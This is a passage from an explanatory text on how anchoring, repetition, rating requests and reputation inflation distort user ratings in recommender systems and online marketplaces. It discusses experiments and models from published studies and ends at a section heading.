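When a recommender displays its predictions, anchoring interferes with both uses of the ratings that users then give. The company compares these ratings with the predictions to see how accurate the system is, and the system learns from them.

Showing users a prediction can make it look more accurate than it is. Suppose the system predicts four stars for a film that Joe would otherwise give three. If seeing the prediction moves his rating 35% of the way toward it, he gives 3.35, and the company records an error of 0.65 stars instead of 1. This happened in the joke experiment. When the displayed prediction was 1.5 stars above the unaltered one, ratings averaged 0.53 above the unaltered one, so the displayed prediction looked only 0.97 stars too high. Jokes shown without a prediction had ratings averaging 0.04 below the unaltered prediction, and compared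 with those ratings, the displayed prediction would have been 1.54 stars too high. Displaying the prediction therefore reduced its measured error by over a third.

A recommender without such a consistent lean seems to gain much less apparent accuracy from anchoring. The averages and spreads that Adomavicius and colleagues report imply that the root-mean-square error of the genuine predictions was about 0.99 stars for jokes where people saw the prediction and 1.07 where they didn't. In the television experiment, it was 0.97 with the prediction and 0.95 without. If everyone had moved 35% of the way from their own opinion to the number, the error should have fallen by about 35%. It may not have done so because people respond more to whether a number looks high or low than to how far it is from their own opinion. The MovieLens figures fit this too. If members saw the site's predictions before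 rating, anchoring was far too weak to make those predictions look accurate.

The feedback loop therefore mainly hides consistent bias in a recommender's predictions. If a recommender overrates every sequel by a star, its users will also rate sequels somewhat too high, so their ratings will partly agree with its predictions. Testing a new system on stored ratings also puts it at a disadvantage, because the old system's predictions influenced those ratings.

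The shifted ratings also impair the second use, learning, because they become training data. Adomavicius and colleagues ask whether two people who gave the same rating after seeing different predictions have the same taste. If one gave four stars after seeing 4.5 and the other gave four after seeing 2.5, the figure for jokes suggests their unprompted ratings would have been about 0.7 stars apart. Collaborative filtering treats the two as agreeing, and this error affects its predictions for similar users.

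This effect doesn't necessarily keep growing. Suppose a film page shows the average of all ratings so far. The first visitor gives the film four stars, and every later visitor privately thinks it deserves three. The next table compares visitors who rate honestly with visitors who move their ratings 35% of the way toward the displayed average.

| Ratings after the first | Average if everyone is honest | Average with the 35% pull |
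|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.09 | 3.23 |
| 100 | 3.01 | 3.06 |

The error shrinks in both columns because each visitor still adds some of their own opinion. It shrinks more slowly with the pull, and after 100 ratings it is nearly six times as large as with honest visitors. The example assumes that people keep rating the film. This assumption fails if a low first rating leads a recommender to stop showing it. Whether an algorithm can recover from this depends on how strongly reports follow earlier ones, as bandit models of herding show in detail.

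The shift is hard to subtract from stored ratings because it varies so much between users and items, as *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) reports. Measuring accuracy without this bias is easier, because the platform can hide the number from a random share of users and compare its predictions with their ratings. The 2019 display study did this on a small scale. Participants rated some jokes without seeing a prediction, and the recommender's predictions for those jokes differed from their ratings by only 0.005 stars on average.

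## Experiments on repetition: ratings when similar items keep coming

Someone who has seen nine cat videos in a row may rate a tenth differently than if it had come first, and a platform can't hide those earlier videos the way it can hide its predicted ratings. Standard bandit algorithms are built on the assumption that an arm's average reward doesn't depend on how often it is picked, which rules out this effect. Liu and colleagues tested the assumption in their comics experiment, where the reward was an enjoyment score from 1 to 9, and concluded that it is false. They are probably right, but their evidence is weaker than it looks, and we can't tell from it whether people's enjoyment changed or only their scores.

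### Fifty comics in two orders

Two groups read the same 50 comics, ten from each of five series: a conservative political cartoon, a liberal one, a family strip, an office strip and a gag strip. One group of 40 readers saw the series in rotation, so every fifth comic came from the same series. The other 38 readers read all ten comics from one series, then all ten from the next. The order within each series was the same for everybody. If enjoyment of a comic doesn't depend on what came before it, both groups should give each series the same average score, apart from chance.

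Readers had to wait ten seconds before submitting a score for a comic and then answer a question about it, such as how many characters it had. The slider showed no starting position, since one could have anchored the scores. Across all groups in the study, 360 people finished, and the analysis excludes 44 of them for failing too many of the checks.

Liu and colleagues used a permutation test to judge whether a gap between the two groups could be due to chance. If the order makes no difference, it doesn't matter which group a reader was in. So a program shuffles the 78 readers into new groups of 40 and 38, calculates the gap between their averages, and repeats this 10,000 times. If 40 of the shuffles give a gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.004.

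The table gives the average score in the rotation minus the average score in blocks, so a positive number means readers scored the series higher when it alternated with others.

| Series | All readers | p-value | Occasional readers | Daily readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal political | 0.57 | below 0.001 | 1.48 | −0.66 |
| Conservative political | 0.45 | 0.004 | 1.27 | −0.69 |
| Family | 0.29 | 0.025 | 0.78 | −0.39 |
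| Gag | 0.13 | 0.275 | 0.64 | −0.56 |
| Office | 0.05 | 0.694 | 0.55 | −0.65 |

Among all readers, three of the five gaps are significant at the threshold Liu and colleagues chose, which allows a 10% risk of at least one false positive across the five tests. At the more usual 5%, the gap for the family strip would no longer be significant. The largest gap has a 95% interval of 0.30 to 0.84.

Even the political results are less certain than these numbers make them look. The intervals come from resampling individual scores, which treats a reader's ten scores for a series as independent, even though a generous reader scores all ten generously. Shuffling whole readers should avoid this problem, yet the resulting p-values are almost exactly what the narrow intervals imply. Readers' totals over the 50 comics ranged from roughly 200 to 430 points. With that much variation between readers, the average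 gap of 0.30 points per comic has a margin of error of about half a point either way.

The figures for single series are also hard to interpret because a low score in the block group could reflect general tiredness. Everyone in that group read the series in the same order, so they had all read 40 comics before they reached the last series. In the rotation, every series appeared throughout the session. Averaging over all five series removes most of this problem, which is another reason to trust the 0.30 more than the 0.57.

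### Daily and occasional readers

The 45 occasional comics readers rated every series higher in the rotation, by 0.94 points on average, while the 33 daily readers rated every series higher in the blocks, by 0.59. The gap between the groups is about 1.5 points, with a margin of error of around one point, so it has better support than the overall result. Still, each average comes from only 16 to 23 people, and Liu and colleagues split the readers this way to better understand their main result.

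Among occasional readers, the gap in scores between the two orders grew during the session, as it should if repetition gradually wore people out. Among daily readers, it stayed about the same. That is harder to explain by repetition, since nobody had experienced any at the start. If chance had put the more generous daily readers in the block group, the gap would look as it does, steady over time and similar for all five series. The data are public, so anyone can check this by comparing the two groups' scores for the first comic, which was the same for both. Any gap there must come from the readers, since nothing came before it.

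Chen and Redden (2024) found a more general benefit from blocks. *Better Together* reports six studies, with snacks, TikTok videos, art, music and other things, in which enjoyment faded more slowly when similar items came together than when they were mixed. People who got similar items together also paid more attention to the details. The benefit disappeared when regular distractions interrupted the sequence or when the items had little detail to notice. Liu and colleagues' readers had to answer a question after every comic, which seems much like a regular distraction and may be why blocks did so little for most of them.

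### Total scores and satisfaction afterwards

In the study's other groups, readers either chose the next series themselves or had a bandit algorithm choose it. There were four algorithms:

- Explore-then-commit sampled the series for about six comics and then stayed with the one that had scored best.
- Upper confidence bound picked the series with the highest average so far, plus a bonus for series it had tried less often.
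- Thompson sampling drew a plausible score for each series, given the reader's scores so far, and picked the highest.
- Epsilon-greedy picked the series with the best average 90% of the time and a random one otherwise.

Afterwards, the researchers asked everyone whether the comics had captured their preferences well.

| How readers got their next series | Average total score | Said yes afterwards |
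|---|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit | 324 | 77% |
| Upper confidence bound | 324 | 75% |
| Own choice | 319 | 81% |
| Rotation | 317 | 78% |
| Thompson sampling | 312 | 73% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 308 | 80% |
| Blocks | 302 | 63% |

The methods rank differently in the two columns. Epsilon-greedy has the second-lowest total but the second-highest satisfaction. If this difference held up, it would be a problem for bandit algorithms, which aim only to maximise the total. But most groups had only about 40 people, so one person's answer moves the satisfaction percentage by about 2.5 points. The only group clearly less satisfied than the people who chose for themselves was the one that read in blocks. Liu and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory.

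The top row gives a reason not to blame repetition too quickly. Those readers got about 44 consecutive comics from a single series, far more than anyone in the block group, yet their average total was the highest, though not by a meaningful margin. The algorithm had picked a series they seemed to like, while people in the block group had to read ten comics from every series, including the ones they disliked.

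### Familiarity and boredom

Psychologists have found that repetition can either increase or decrease how much people like something. The increase is called the mere-exposure effect, in which people tend to like things better simply because they have come across them before. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) retells a classic example from 1968, when someone completely covered by a black bag attended a course at Oregon State University. The other students were hostile at first and friendly later. In an experiment closer to recommendation, people saw pictures of made-up products in different proportions, and each extra exposure raised their rating of a product's proportions by about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale. When the exposure drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain was only 0.03.

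Satiation, or boredom with the same thing, works in the other direction. *Bored?* (O'Brien, 2026) defines the broader idea of hedonic adaptation as the tendency of emotional reactions to weaken with repeated exposure. It applies to bad experiences as well as good ones, so a new car becomes less thrilling and a noisy street may become less unpleasant. Both effects can be fast. Curmei and colleagues cite one study in which happiness with a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between the ten-second and one-minute marks, and another in which looking at a painting three times for 15 seconds lowered the score by about 12 points.

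If familiarity helps first and boredom takes over later, liking should rise to a peak and then fall, which researchers call an inverted-U curve. Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022), in *Discovery Dynamics*, looked for this curve in Deezer's listening records. They took 124 tracks from seven new albums and followed 125,000 users who encountered at least one of the tracks 40 times within two months. If the user let the song play for at least 30 seconds, that counted as listening. They then fitted a curve to the chance of listening at each exposure:

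strength of interest at exposure x = 0.7952 + 0.0048x − 0.0002x²

The model converts this number into a probability of listening, which rises only slightly, from 78.9% at the second exposure to a peak of 79.5% at the twelfth, and then falls to 74.8% at the fortieth. The researchers note, however, that a symmetrical curve doesn't fit the data completely. For 30 classic rock albums, which most users presumably knew already, the chance of listening only fell.

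The sample also leaves out people who got bored of a song before reaching 40 plays. A follow-up, *Ex2Vec* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2023), included people with as few as five exposures to a song and grouped them by their total. Interest followed the inverted U among those with 17 or more exposures, but only declined among those with 5 to 16. The rise therefore seems limited to people who turn out to like a song a lot, and a recommender that repeats every new song a dozen times in the hope that people will come to like it would annoy many of them.

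Curmei and colleagues turn these psychological effects into rules that a simulation can use. As in matrix factorisation, a rating depends on the match between the user's tastes and the item's traits, plus random noise. In their rule for mere exposure, each item the user sees pulls the user's taste toward it:

new taste = old taste + γ × (item's traits − old taste)

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the pull. Suppose a user's taste for sport is −0.5 and each sports video has a trait of 1. With γ at 0.2, the user's taste moves to −0.2 after the first video and 0.04 after the second, so two videos turn a mild dislike into a very slight liking. The rule for hedonic adaptation instead brings ratings back toward the user's baseline, whatever the platform shows. A third rule, based on research into reward and punishment, moves taste toward items that turn out better than the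 user expected and away from those that turn out worse.

In *Ex2Vec*, Sguerra and colleagues point out that the mere-exposure rule doesn't allow for boredom, or for someone discovering the Rolling Stones without liking the Beatles less. In their model, each play of a song brings the user closer to that song only. The effect of a play fades with time, and interest rises and then falls as the song becomes more familiar.

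Curmei and colleagues model ratings as depending only on taste and noise, so in their models any systematic change in ratings must come from a change in taste. This is a reasonable simplification for studying how tastes might shift. But a company that fitted such a model to real ratings would mistake changes in how people use the scale for changes in what they like.

### When being asked changes the experience

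Studies of repetition usually ask people for ratings repeatedly, which may itself affect the results. Stephanie Hong and Ed O'Brien tested this in a paper that the *Journal of Consumer Research* published online in September 2026. *Frequent rating requests can change how customers experience a service* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that they ran eight studies and eight replications with 16,311 people in total, using games, food, songs, videos and artwork. Rating repeatedly made people notice small changes from one round to the next. People who kept rating an experience lost enjoyment faster when it was getting less appealing, and noticed the improvement more when it was getting better.

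Hong and O'Brien report that annoyance at constant questions, the obvious alternative explanation, didn't account for the results in most of the tests where they checked for it. The pattern of results also counts against this explanation, since annoyance should make a good experience worse, not make its improvement more noticeable. Nordqvist gives the direction of the effect but not its size, so it's hard to say how much a platform should worry.

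Five earlier studies also fit the explanation that people get more bored when something draws their attention to repetition. *Collective Satiation* (2017) reports that people tire of an experience faster when they share it with others, because thinking about others going through it again makes the repetition more obvious.

If this is right, asking for a rating changes the enjoyment it is supposed to measure. A platform that asks after every item learns how much people enjoy its items under those conditions, and users who never see the question may be less bored. The effect should be small for a company like Kuaishou, which rarely asks. It could be larger in the comics experiment, where everyone rated all 50 comics. Both groups answered equally often, but people reading ten similar comics in a row may have found it easier to compare each one with the last.

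A question asked after an experience can also change how people rate it without changing the experience itself. In *How Does Rating Specific Features of an Experience Alter Consumers' Overall Evaluations*, Mehr and Simmons (2024) ran ten experiments and found that people give a mediocre experience a higher overall rating if they also rate specific parts of it, such as a restaurant's food, service and ambiance. Hong and O'Brien's participants also had to report their enjoyment, so frequent rating could have changed how strictly they judged as well as how much they enjoyed themselves.

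### Enjoyment or standards

Suppose Joe watches four thrillers in a row and scores them 8, 7, 6 and 6. He may be tired of thrillers, or he may have enjoyed all four equally but raised his standard for an 8 after the first. Liu and colleagues describe their result as a change in preferences, but a change in standards could also produce it. In the rotation, a reader could compare each political cartoon with a strip about family or office life, whereas in blocks the obvious comparison was with another cartoon by the same artist.

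Nelson, Meyvis and Galak (2009), in *Enhancing the Television-Viewing Experience through Commercial Interruptions*, found in six studies that commercials can make a programme more enjoyable, even though viewers would rather avoid them. Enjoyment fades as people get used to the programme, and an interruption restores it. But a break also gives people time to forget what they were comparing things with, so a rating that recovers after a break doesn't show why it had fallen. If Joe scores a thriller 8 again after a week off, either his appetite for thrillers has recovered or his standard has dropped back to where it was.

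Behaviour is better evidence, because skipping a song doesn't involve a rating scale. The Deezer records suggest that repetition does reduce people's interest, at least in music. They don't show how much of a fall in ratings reflects that loss of interest, though. People sometimes skip songs they like because they aren't in the mood for them, and a new album may lose its appeal with time as well as with the number of plays.

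An experiment could combine both kinds of evidence. One group reads ten comics from a single series while the other reads ten from a mix of series. Both then rate the same two comics, one from the repeated series and one from a series that nobody in the experiment has seen yet. Finally, they can either read another comic from the repeated series or do something else. The explanations predict different results for the first group compared with the second:

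| What repetition changed | Rating of the repeated series | Rating of the new series | Willingness to read more of the repeated series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment of that series | Lower | About the same | Lower |
| Standards for all comics | Lower | Lower | About the same |
| Standards for that series only | Lower | About the same | About the same |

The choice at the end is needed to distinguish the first and third explanations, because they predict the same ratings. Both groups read ten comics beforehand, so general tiredness should affect them equally. The first group could still rate the new series higher just because it comes as a relief, so the predictions in that column are the least certain.

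A further test would have some people rate every comic and others only the last one. Both groups would read the same comics, but only the first would have earlier scores to be consistent with. If the groups' final scores matched, earlier ratings probably weren't setting the standard. If they differed, the cause could be either standards or the effect that Hong and O'Brien describe, and the researchers would again need to look at people's choices.

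### Varying the items or correcting the ratings

The lower ratings are accurate if people enjoy the items less, and the algorithm should then show them something else for a while. If only their standards have changed, the items are as good as ever, so the algorithm should correct the ratings and keep showing the items. Bandit models in which the bias in feedback grows with past choices deal with this second case. Applying the wrong remedy can make recommendations worse.

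Say a user enjoys series A at 7 points and series B at 6. When the algorithm shows A repeatedly, its ratings drop by half a point each time until they reach 4, and one comic from B is enough to bring them back to 7. B's ratings never change. The user's average enjoyment per comic, in the long run, then depends on what the drop means:

| What the algorithm does | If enjoyment fell | If only standards changed |
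|---|---|---|
| Always shows A | 4 | 7 |
| Alternates A and B | 6.5 | 6.5 |

With these numbers, an algorithm that can't determine whether the drop was real should alternate between A and B, because alternating loses half a point if the drop wasn't real, while sticking with A loses 2.5 points if it was. The argument is weaker if B is much worse than A, because each comic from B then loses more points.

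Real satiation also undermines the usual definition of regret, which compares the algorithm with always choosing the best arm. If enjoyment falls, the highest average from a single series here is 6, from always showing B. Alternating gives 6.5, so its regret would be negative. Liu and colleagues say regret should instead compare the algorithm with a policy that adapts to the user's changing preferences.

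Platforms shouldn't avoid all repetition. *Enjoy It Again* (O'Brien, 2019) reports seven studies with 3,356 people, in which repeating an experience was often less dull than people expected. In one study, visitors leaving a museum exhibit rated it and predicted how much they would enjoy going through it again straight away. Other visitors did go through it again, and they enjoyed the second visit more than the first group had predicted. A platform that asks users how much variety they want may therefore give them too much variety.

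A platform would do better to vary how many other items come between two similar ones in a small random share of sessions, then compare both ratings and skip rates. If longer gaps raise ratings and reduce skipping, people probably needed the variety. If they raise ratings but don't affect skipping, a change in the standards people rate by becomes more likely, and adding variety would then mean showing people fewer of the things they like to get higher ratings.

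## Marketplace records: ratings that rise faster than satisfaction

Rating standards can also shift slowly across a whole market. Koren suspected that this had happened on Netflix in 2004 but had only star ratings to check. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) used a second record of the same customers' satisfaction to estimate that much of a long rise in ratings came from people giving more stars for the same experience.

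### From 33% to 85% perfect scores

Filippas and colleagues' main data cover more than 5 million transactions over more than ten years in a large online labour market. Employers use it to hire people for remote work such as programming, graphic design and data entry. When a contract ends, the employer scores the worker from 1 to 5 on six points, including skills, communication and keeping to schedule, and the site combines these scores into a weighted average. The employer can also write a comment.

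The average score rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, according to the 2019 working paper by Filippas and colleagues. About half a star of that increase came in 2007 alone. The share of perfect scores rose from 33% to 85%. The paper's introduction describes this as a six-year change in the share of workers with five stars, but its data section describes it as a change in the share of contracts between the start and end of the sample, more than nine years apart. The second description fits the paper's graphs.

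Ratings also rose, though by much less, on four other marketplaces: a rival labour site, a home-sharing site, a site for renting durable goods and one for services. The increases there were a few tenths of a star. The service marketplace assigns a provider to each customer, so the rise there can't be explained by customers getting better at choosing one. But Filippas and colleagues could separate changes in satisfaction from changes in rating standards only on the main site, where they had records of individual transactions.

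### Better work or lower standards

Ratings may have risen because workers improved, bad workers left, or the site got better at matching people with jobs. Filippas and colleagues found the same upward trend among first-time employers, first-time workers, pairs who had worked together before, cheap jobs and expensive ones. Bad workers leaving can't easily explain the rise among first-time workers, since nobody had rated them yet. But the newcomers of 2015 may have been better than those of 2007, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether employers were more satisfied.

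The written comments can help, because employers have less reason to inflate them. The site doesn't average comments or show them when employers first screen applicants, and a worker will find it harder to complain about a lukewarm tone than about a missing star. Filippas and colleagues trained a program on 1,492 comments from the earliest quarter to predict the score from the words. They then ran it on later comments, to estimate what score the same words would have earned at the start:

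share due to lower standards = (actual rise − rise predicted from comments) / actual rise

The actual average rose by 0.90 stars, from 3.96 to 4.86, while the average predicted from the comments rose by only 0.29, to 4.25. That leaves 0.61 stars, or 68% of the increase, to be explained by lower standards.

They also trained the program on a larger set of later comments, and compared the scores that went with the same sentences in 2008 and 2015. The results differ a good deal from those in an earlier version of the paper, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017):

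| Method | Stars due to lower standards, 2017 version | Share | Stars due to lower standards, 2019 version | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program trained on earliest comments | 0.39 of 1.09 | 36% | 0.61 of 0.90 | 68% |
| Program trained on later comments | 0.52 of 1.09 | 48% | 0.51 of 0.90 | 57% |
| Matching sentences, 2008 and 2015 | 0.10 of 0.35 | 30% | 0.11 of 0.21 | 52% |

In the last two rows, the number of stars due to lower standards barely changed. The share went up because the total rise was smaller in the later version. The rise may be smaller because that version leaves out contracts worth $10 or less, to remove mistakes and trial jobs. The 2022 abstract gives no percentage. About half a star over the whole period is probably a better summary than any of the shares, though the first row shows how much even that figure depends on the details.

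Filippas and colleagues regard their estimates as lower bounds, because written praise inflates too. One employer, for example, described a job as the most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development. But the method can also overestimate inflation. Suppose half of the employers who wrote "thank you" in 2007 were delighted and gave five stars, while the other half were lukewarm and gave three. The program learns to predict four stars for "thank you". If workers then improve so much that everyone who writes it is delighted, the average score rises to five, the program still predicts four, and the method counts a full star of real improvement as inflation. Comparing identical sentences has the same flaw.

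This matters less for harsh words, which satisfied people rarely use. In the 2020 version, Filippas and colleagues report that work that employers called "terrible" got 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. Better work seems unlikely to explain this increase.

Filippas put the conclusion more strongly in *Five-Star Rating?* (2022), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, saying of the rise that "it's not because people are more satisfied with what they receive". The 2019 estimates don't support that, because even the largest leaves about a third of the rise to be explained by better experiences.

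### What employers said in private

In April 2013, the site also began asking employers whether they would hire the worker again for a similar project. It promised not to show the answer to the worker or to other employers. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4% of public scores in the same period were three stars or lower.

Among employers who privately answered "definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave the worker around four stars or more, almost as many as gave one star. The opposite mismatch was rare. About 96% of those who answered "definitely yes" gave a public score above 4.75.

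The gap shows that employers' public scores were too high, but not that employers became more lenient over time. To test whether they did, Filippas and colleagues use a private score from 0 to 10, which replaced the question in June 2014. Over the following months, the average private score fell slightly while the average public score for the same contracts rose slightly. They conclude that employers were becoming less satisfied and lowering their public standards at the same time.

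Employers could instead have become harsher in their private ratings, perhaps as they came to trust that those ratings would stay secret. Filippas and colleagues checked that employers understood the private scale and that the proportion using it stayed steady, but neither check rules this out. The comparison also covers less than a year, and most of the increase in public scores had happened long before it began.

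### Why kindness could push ratings up

Employers' reluctance to hurt workers explains why ratings are high, but it wouldn't make them keep rising if it stayed constant. Filippas and colleagues argue that how much a score harms a worker depends on the scores other workers get. When the average is 3.7, three stars looks a little weak, so an employer who doesn't want to damage the worker's prospects gives four. As more employers do this, the average climbs until four stars looks weak too, and employers who want to avoid harming a worker have to give five.

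Their mathematical model is simpler, with only two ratings, good and bad. A share θ of workers are strong and do a job well with probability H. The rest do so with the lower probability L. The next employer sees the worker's latest rating, works out how likely the worker is to be strong, and pays accordingly. A bad rating therefore costs the worker the difference between the two wages:

penalty = θ(1 − θ)(H − L)² / (k − pk²)

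Here k is the share of jobs that go badly, and p is the share of employers who would honestly report a bad job. An employer gets a fixed benefit b from being honest, such as the satisfaction of telling the truth. But each employer also feels some fraction c of the worker's penalty, as guilt or as trouble from an angry worker. After a bad job, an employer gives a bad rating only if b is greater than c × penalty. Nobody in the model gives a bad rating after a good job.

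Suppose half the workers are strong, with H at 0.9 and L at 0.5, so 30% of jobs go badly. If every employer is honest, 70% of ratings are good and the penalty is 0.19. Let b be 0.05 and spread c evenly between 0 and 1. At a penalty of 0.19, only employers with c below about 0.26 want to stay honest. As the others start giving good ratings to bad work, a good rating becomes weaker evidence of skill and earns the worker less, so the penalty shrinks and more employers are willing to be honest. The market settles with about 34% of employers honest and a penalty of 0.15. By then 90% of ratings are good, although the work is the same.

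In the model, the penalty for a bad rating falls as ratings inflate, whereas in the verbal argument a given score does more and more damage. The model can't represent this growing damage because it has only two ratings, so the score that counts as bad can't move from three stars to four. Ratings in the model rise gradually because everyone starts out honest and, in each round, only employers who have just had a bad job reconsider. Filippas and colleagues point out that this produces a fast rise that later levels off, as in their data. But any rise towards a maximum of five stars has to level off, so the match is weak evidence for the model.

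### When private scores became public

A better test came in March 2015, when the site announced that it would start showing workers' average private scores on their profiles. It updated each average only after five new scores, so that workers could not identify who had given which score. A low private score could now make a worker less likely to be hired, so the model predicts that employers would become less honest.

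Private scores began to rise at once, while the scores predicted from written comments stayed roughly flat. The gap between them widened by 0.13 points on the ten-point scale. It widened by 0.14 points when Filippas and colleagues compared the same employers before and after, using only people with fewer than 25 contracts. In their preferred estimate, the gap jumped by 0.07 points and then grew by 0.011 points a month. They calculate that the average would reach 10 in about seven years at this rate, but they expect the growth to slow.

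The effect is small so far, and the whole site changed at once, so there was no comparison group of employers whose scores stayed private. Still, the timing and the lack of change in the comments make this the strongest evidence that people rate more generously when their ratings have consequences.

In the 2020 version, Filippas and colleagues also use the private scores to test whether employers rate generously because they fear retaliation or because they don't want to harm workers. Workers couldn't tell who had marked them down, so employers who feared only retaliation should have stayed honest. Scores rose anyway, from which they infer that employers didn't want to harm workers. Another possible explanation is that workers, now that private scores mattered to them, asked for good ones before employers gave them, and it's awkward to refuse someone even if they will never find out. In a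 survey of employers on the site, 20% had felt pressure to leave more positive public feedback.

### Retaliation, reciprocity and sympathy

Where buyers and sellers rate each other, they may also return a good review with a good one, or keep quiet about a bad experience because they fear a bad review in return. Researchers call this reciprocity. Airbnb is an obvious place to look for it, since guests and hosts review each other and ratings are extremely high. Zervas, Proserpio and Byers, in *A First Look at Online Reputation on Airbnb*, found that nearly 95% of properties averaged 4.5 or 5 stars.

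Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2018), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, tested this in an experiment on Airbnb that hid each review until both sides had submitted theirs, so neither could retaliate for a bad review with another. According to Fradkin's later summary, *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, this reduced reciprocity and led more people to leave reviews, but had no detectable effect on market outcomes. Filippas and colleagues report that it lowered the share of five-star reviews by only 1.5 percentage points. So fear of retaliation can't explain most of Airbnb's high ratings. The labour market already hid reviews this way, and its ratings still rose.

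Unhappy buyers who stay silent may distort eBay's ratings more than buyers who give false praise. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, suggest that buyers may fear retaliation or feel bad about speaking negatively. They found that when a seller with a good record gets a negative rating, other buyers become more likely to leave one too, especially if their experience was bad. Buyers may find it easier to complain when they aren't the first. But they may also start to blame the seller for their bad experience, so the pattern doesn't show that guilt had been holding them back.

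Raters' sympathy seems to depend on whom they are rating. In *The Effect of Company Size on Aggregate Word-of-Mouth Valence*, Klostermann, Flaswinkel and colleagues (2025) found that larger companies get worse reviews even after accounting for the quality of the experience. Their 12 studies included controlled experiments and data from Yelp, Amazon, Twitter and Instagram. As an example, the University of Cologne notes that In-N-Out Burger averages 4.03 stars, while the much larger Chick-fil-A averages 3.36. This comparison proves little by itself because the chains serve different food, but the experiments are stronger evidence.

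According to Stone's summary, *The Surprising Reason Small Companies Get Better Reviews*, people feel less empathy for large companies, so they are less likely to share good experiences with them and more likely to share bad ones. Klostermann and colleagues attribute the effect to people's decisions about whether to post, which makes it mainly a selection effect. In the labour market, by contrast, the same employer gave different answers in public and in private.

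Reviewers may also rate differently as they gain experience. Möhlmann, Berente and colleagues describe such a change in *Inflation in Reputation Systems?*, an exploratory study that included interviews with Airbnb users. In their account, newcomers rate fairly candidly, then inflate their ratings as they learn to return favours, and later become candid again out of commitment to other users. If this is typical, a site's average ratings will depend partly on how long its reviewers have used it.

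### Inflation without anyone to hurt

The model predicts no inflation when people rate products such as films, because raters have nobody to feel sorry for. Filippas and colleagues say ratings on such sites do tend to be lower and more spread out, and in some cases are falling. Janssen and Ribar (2025), in *Expertise, accuracy, and reputation inflation in the wine market*, found a counterexample on the wine site Vivino, where the average rating rose from 3.67 in 2014 to 3.86 in 2020 while scores predicted from about 5.4 million English-language reviews stayed flat. People with many followers, whom Janssen and Ribar count as experts, inflated their ratings at least as much as everyone else.

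If drinkers had really been enjoying their wine more, the predicted scores should have risen at least a little, so this result is less vulnerable to the "thank you" problem. But the sample includes at most the 100 latest reviews of each wine, which leaves out the early reviews of popular wines. The reviews from 2014 must therefore come disproportionately from obscure wines, and Janssen and Ribar cite research showing that popular wines score higher on Vivino. The rise could partly reflect a change in which wines the sample covers. Tracking all the reviews of the same wines over time would show how much of the rise this change explains.

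If the Vivino result holds up, kindness to sellers can't be the only cause of rating inflation. Vivino users might be anchoring on the high scores that others have given, but anchoring alone would keep an average where it is, so something else would have to raise it.

### Whether high scores carry less information

Ratings can inflate without losing information. Suppose everyone moves each score halfway to five, so three stars become four and four become 4.5. The ranking stays the same, and anyone who knows the rule can undo it. But if employers give five stars to both adequate and excellent work, no correction to the ratings can recover the difference.

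Filippas and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores depended on who the worker was. If a score reflects skill, a worker's scores within the same quarter should be similar. The share of variation that the worker's identity didn't explain rose from 0.32 in 2007 to 0.70 in 2016, which they interpret as a large loss of information.

The scores probably did lose information, but the size of the loss is doubtful. The calculation fits a separate average for every worker, and an average of two scores will be close to both of them even if the scores are random. With purely random scores, the unexplained share of the variation would be about 0.5 for workers with two jobs each and 0.8 for workers with five. If workers were doing more jobs per quarter by 2016, the share would have risen without any loss of information. Filippas and colleagues say that changing the minimum number of jobs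 required doesn't change the result, which is somewhat reassuring.

### What inflated ratings do to buyers

In *The Consequences of Rating Inflation on Platforms*, Aziz, Li and Telang (2023) tested how rating inflation affects customers at a food delivery company in a large Asian city. The company's ratings had once been so close together that, in one neighbourhood, 35 of 48 restaurants showed 4.1, 4.2 or 4.3 stars, so the company lowered the displayed ratings and spread them out. In April 2017, more than a year later, it removed this adjustment in one neighbourhood and kept it everywhere else.

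In that neighbourhood, the average displayed rating jumped from 3.45 to 4.16 stars, and its variance across restaurants fell by 55%. The food hadn't changed, and neither had the scores that customers gave. Over the next four weeks, compared with the rest of the city:

- Customers placed about 3.5% more orders, although the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.5% to 7.5%.
- They tried about 7% fewer new restaurants, with an interval of roughly 1% to 13%.
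- Sales shifted towards restaurants that were already popular.

Aziz and colleagues suggest that people order more because everything looks better, but stick to places they know because the ratings no longer help them pick a new one. The experiment can't separate the two effects, since the average and the spread changed together. It also treated only one neighbourhood, so a local event during those weeks could have affected thousands of customers at once, and the intervals don't fully account for that. Customers might also get used to the higher ratings after a few months.

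The company then removed the adjustment for the whole city and eventually the whole country, because it cared more about orders at that stage of its growth. A platform may have little incentive to correct rating inflation, even when it knows how. Leaving the inflation in place later limits what the platform can learn, because when customers try fewer new restaurants, its recommender gets less data about the restaurants with the shortest records.

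### Ranking items near the ceiling

Recommenders often choose between items that are all fairly good, and rating inflation makes this much harder. Suppose one worker disappoints 5% of employers and another disappoints 10%. If every disappointed employer gives a bad rating, an algorithm needs about 220 ratings of each worker for the gap between their rates of bad ratings to be twice its standard error. If only a third of disappointed employers give a bad rating, those rates fall to 1.7% and 3.3%, and the algorithm needs about 700 ratings of each. Few freelancers will complete that many jobs. With fewer ratings, the order at the top depends largely on luck, such as whether a worker's disappointed employers happened to be ones who give bad ratings.

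Multiplying the ratings to spread them out doesn't help, because it enlarges the noise along with the gap. The algorithm needs a signal that still varies among highly rated workers, such as private answers, the wording of comments or whether employers hire the worker again. A later section covers remedies that include redesigning the rating question.

More ratings would eventually rank the two workers correctly as long as employers are equally reluctant to criticise both, but they may not be. If a large company disappoints 5% of its customers and all of them leave bad ratings, while a family business disappoints 10% and only a third of them do, the family business gets bad ratings from a smaller share of its customers. An algorithm that ranks by ratings will put the family business first, however many ratings it collects.

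## Who rates, and what happens when a platform asks

Even honest ratings can produce a misleading average, because they come only from people who chose an item and then chose to rate it.

### The J-shaped distribution

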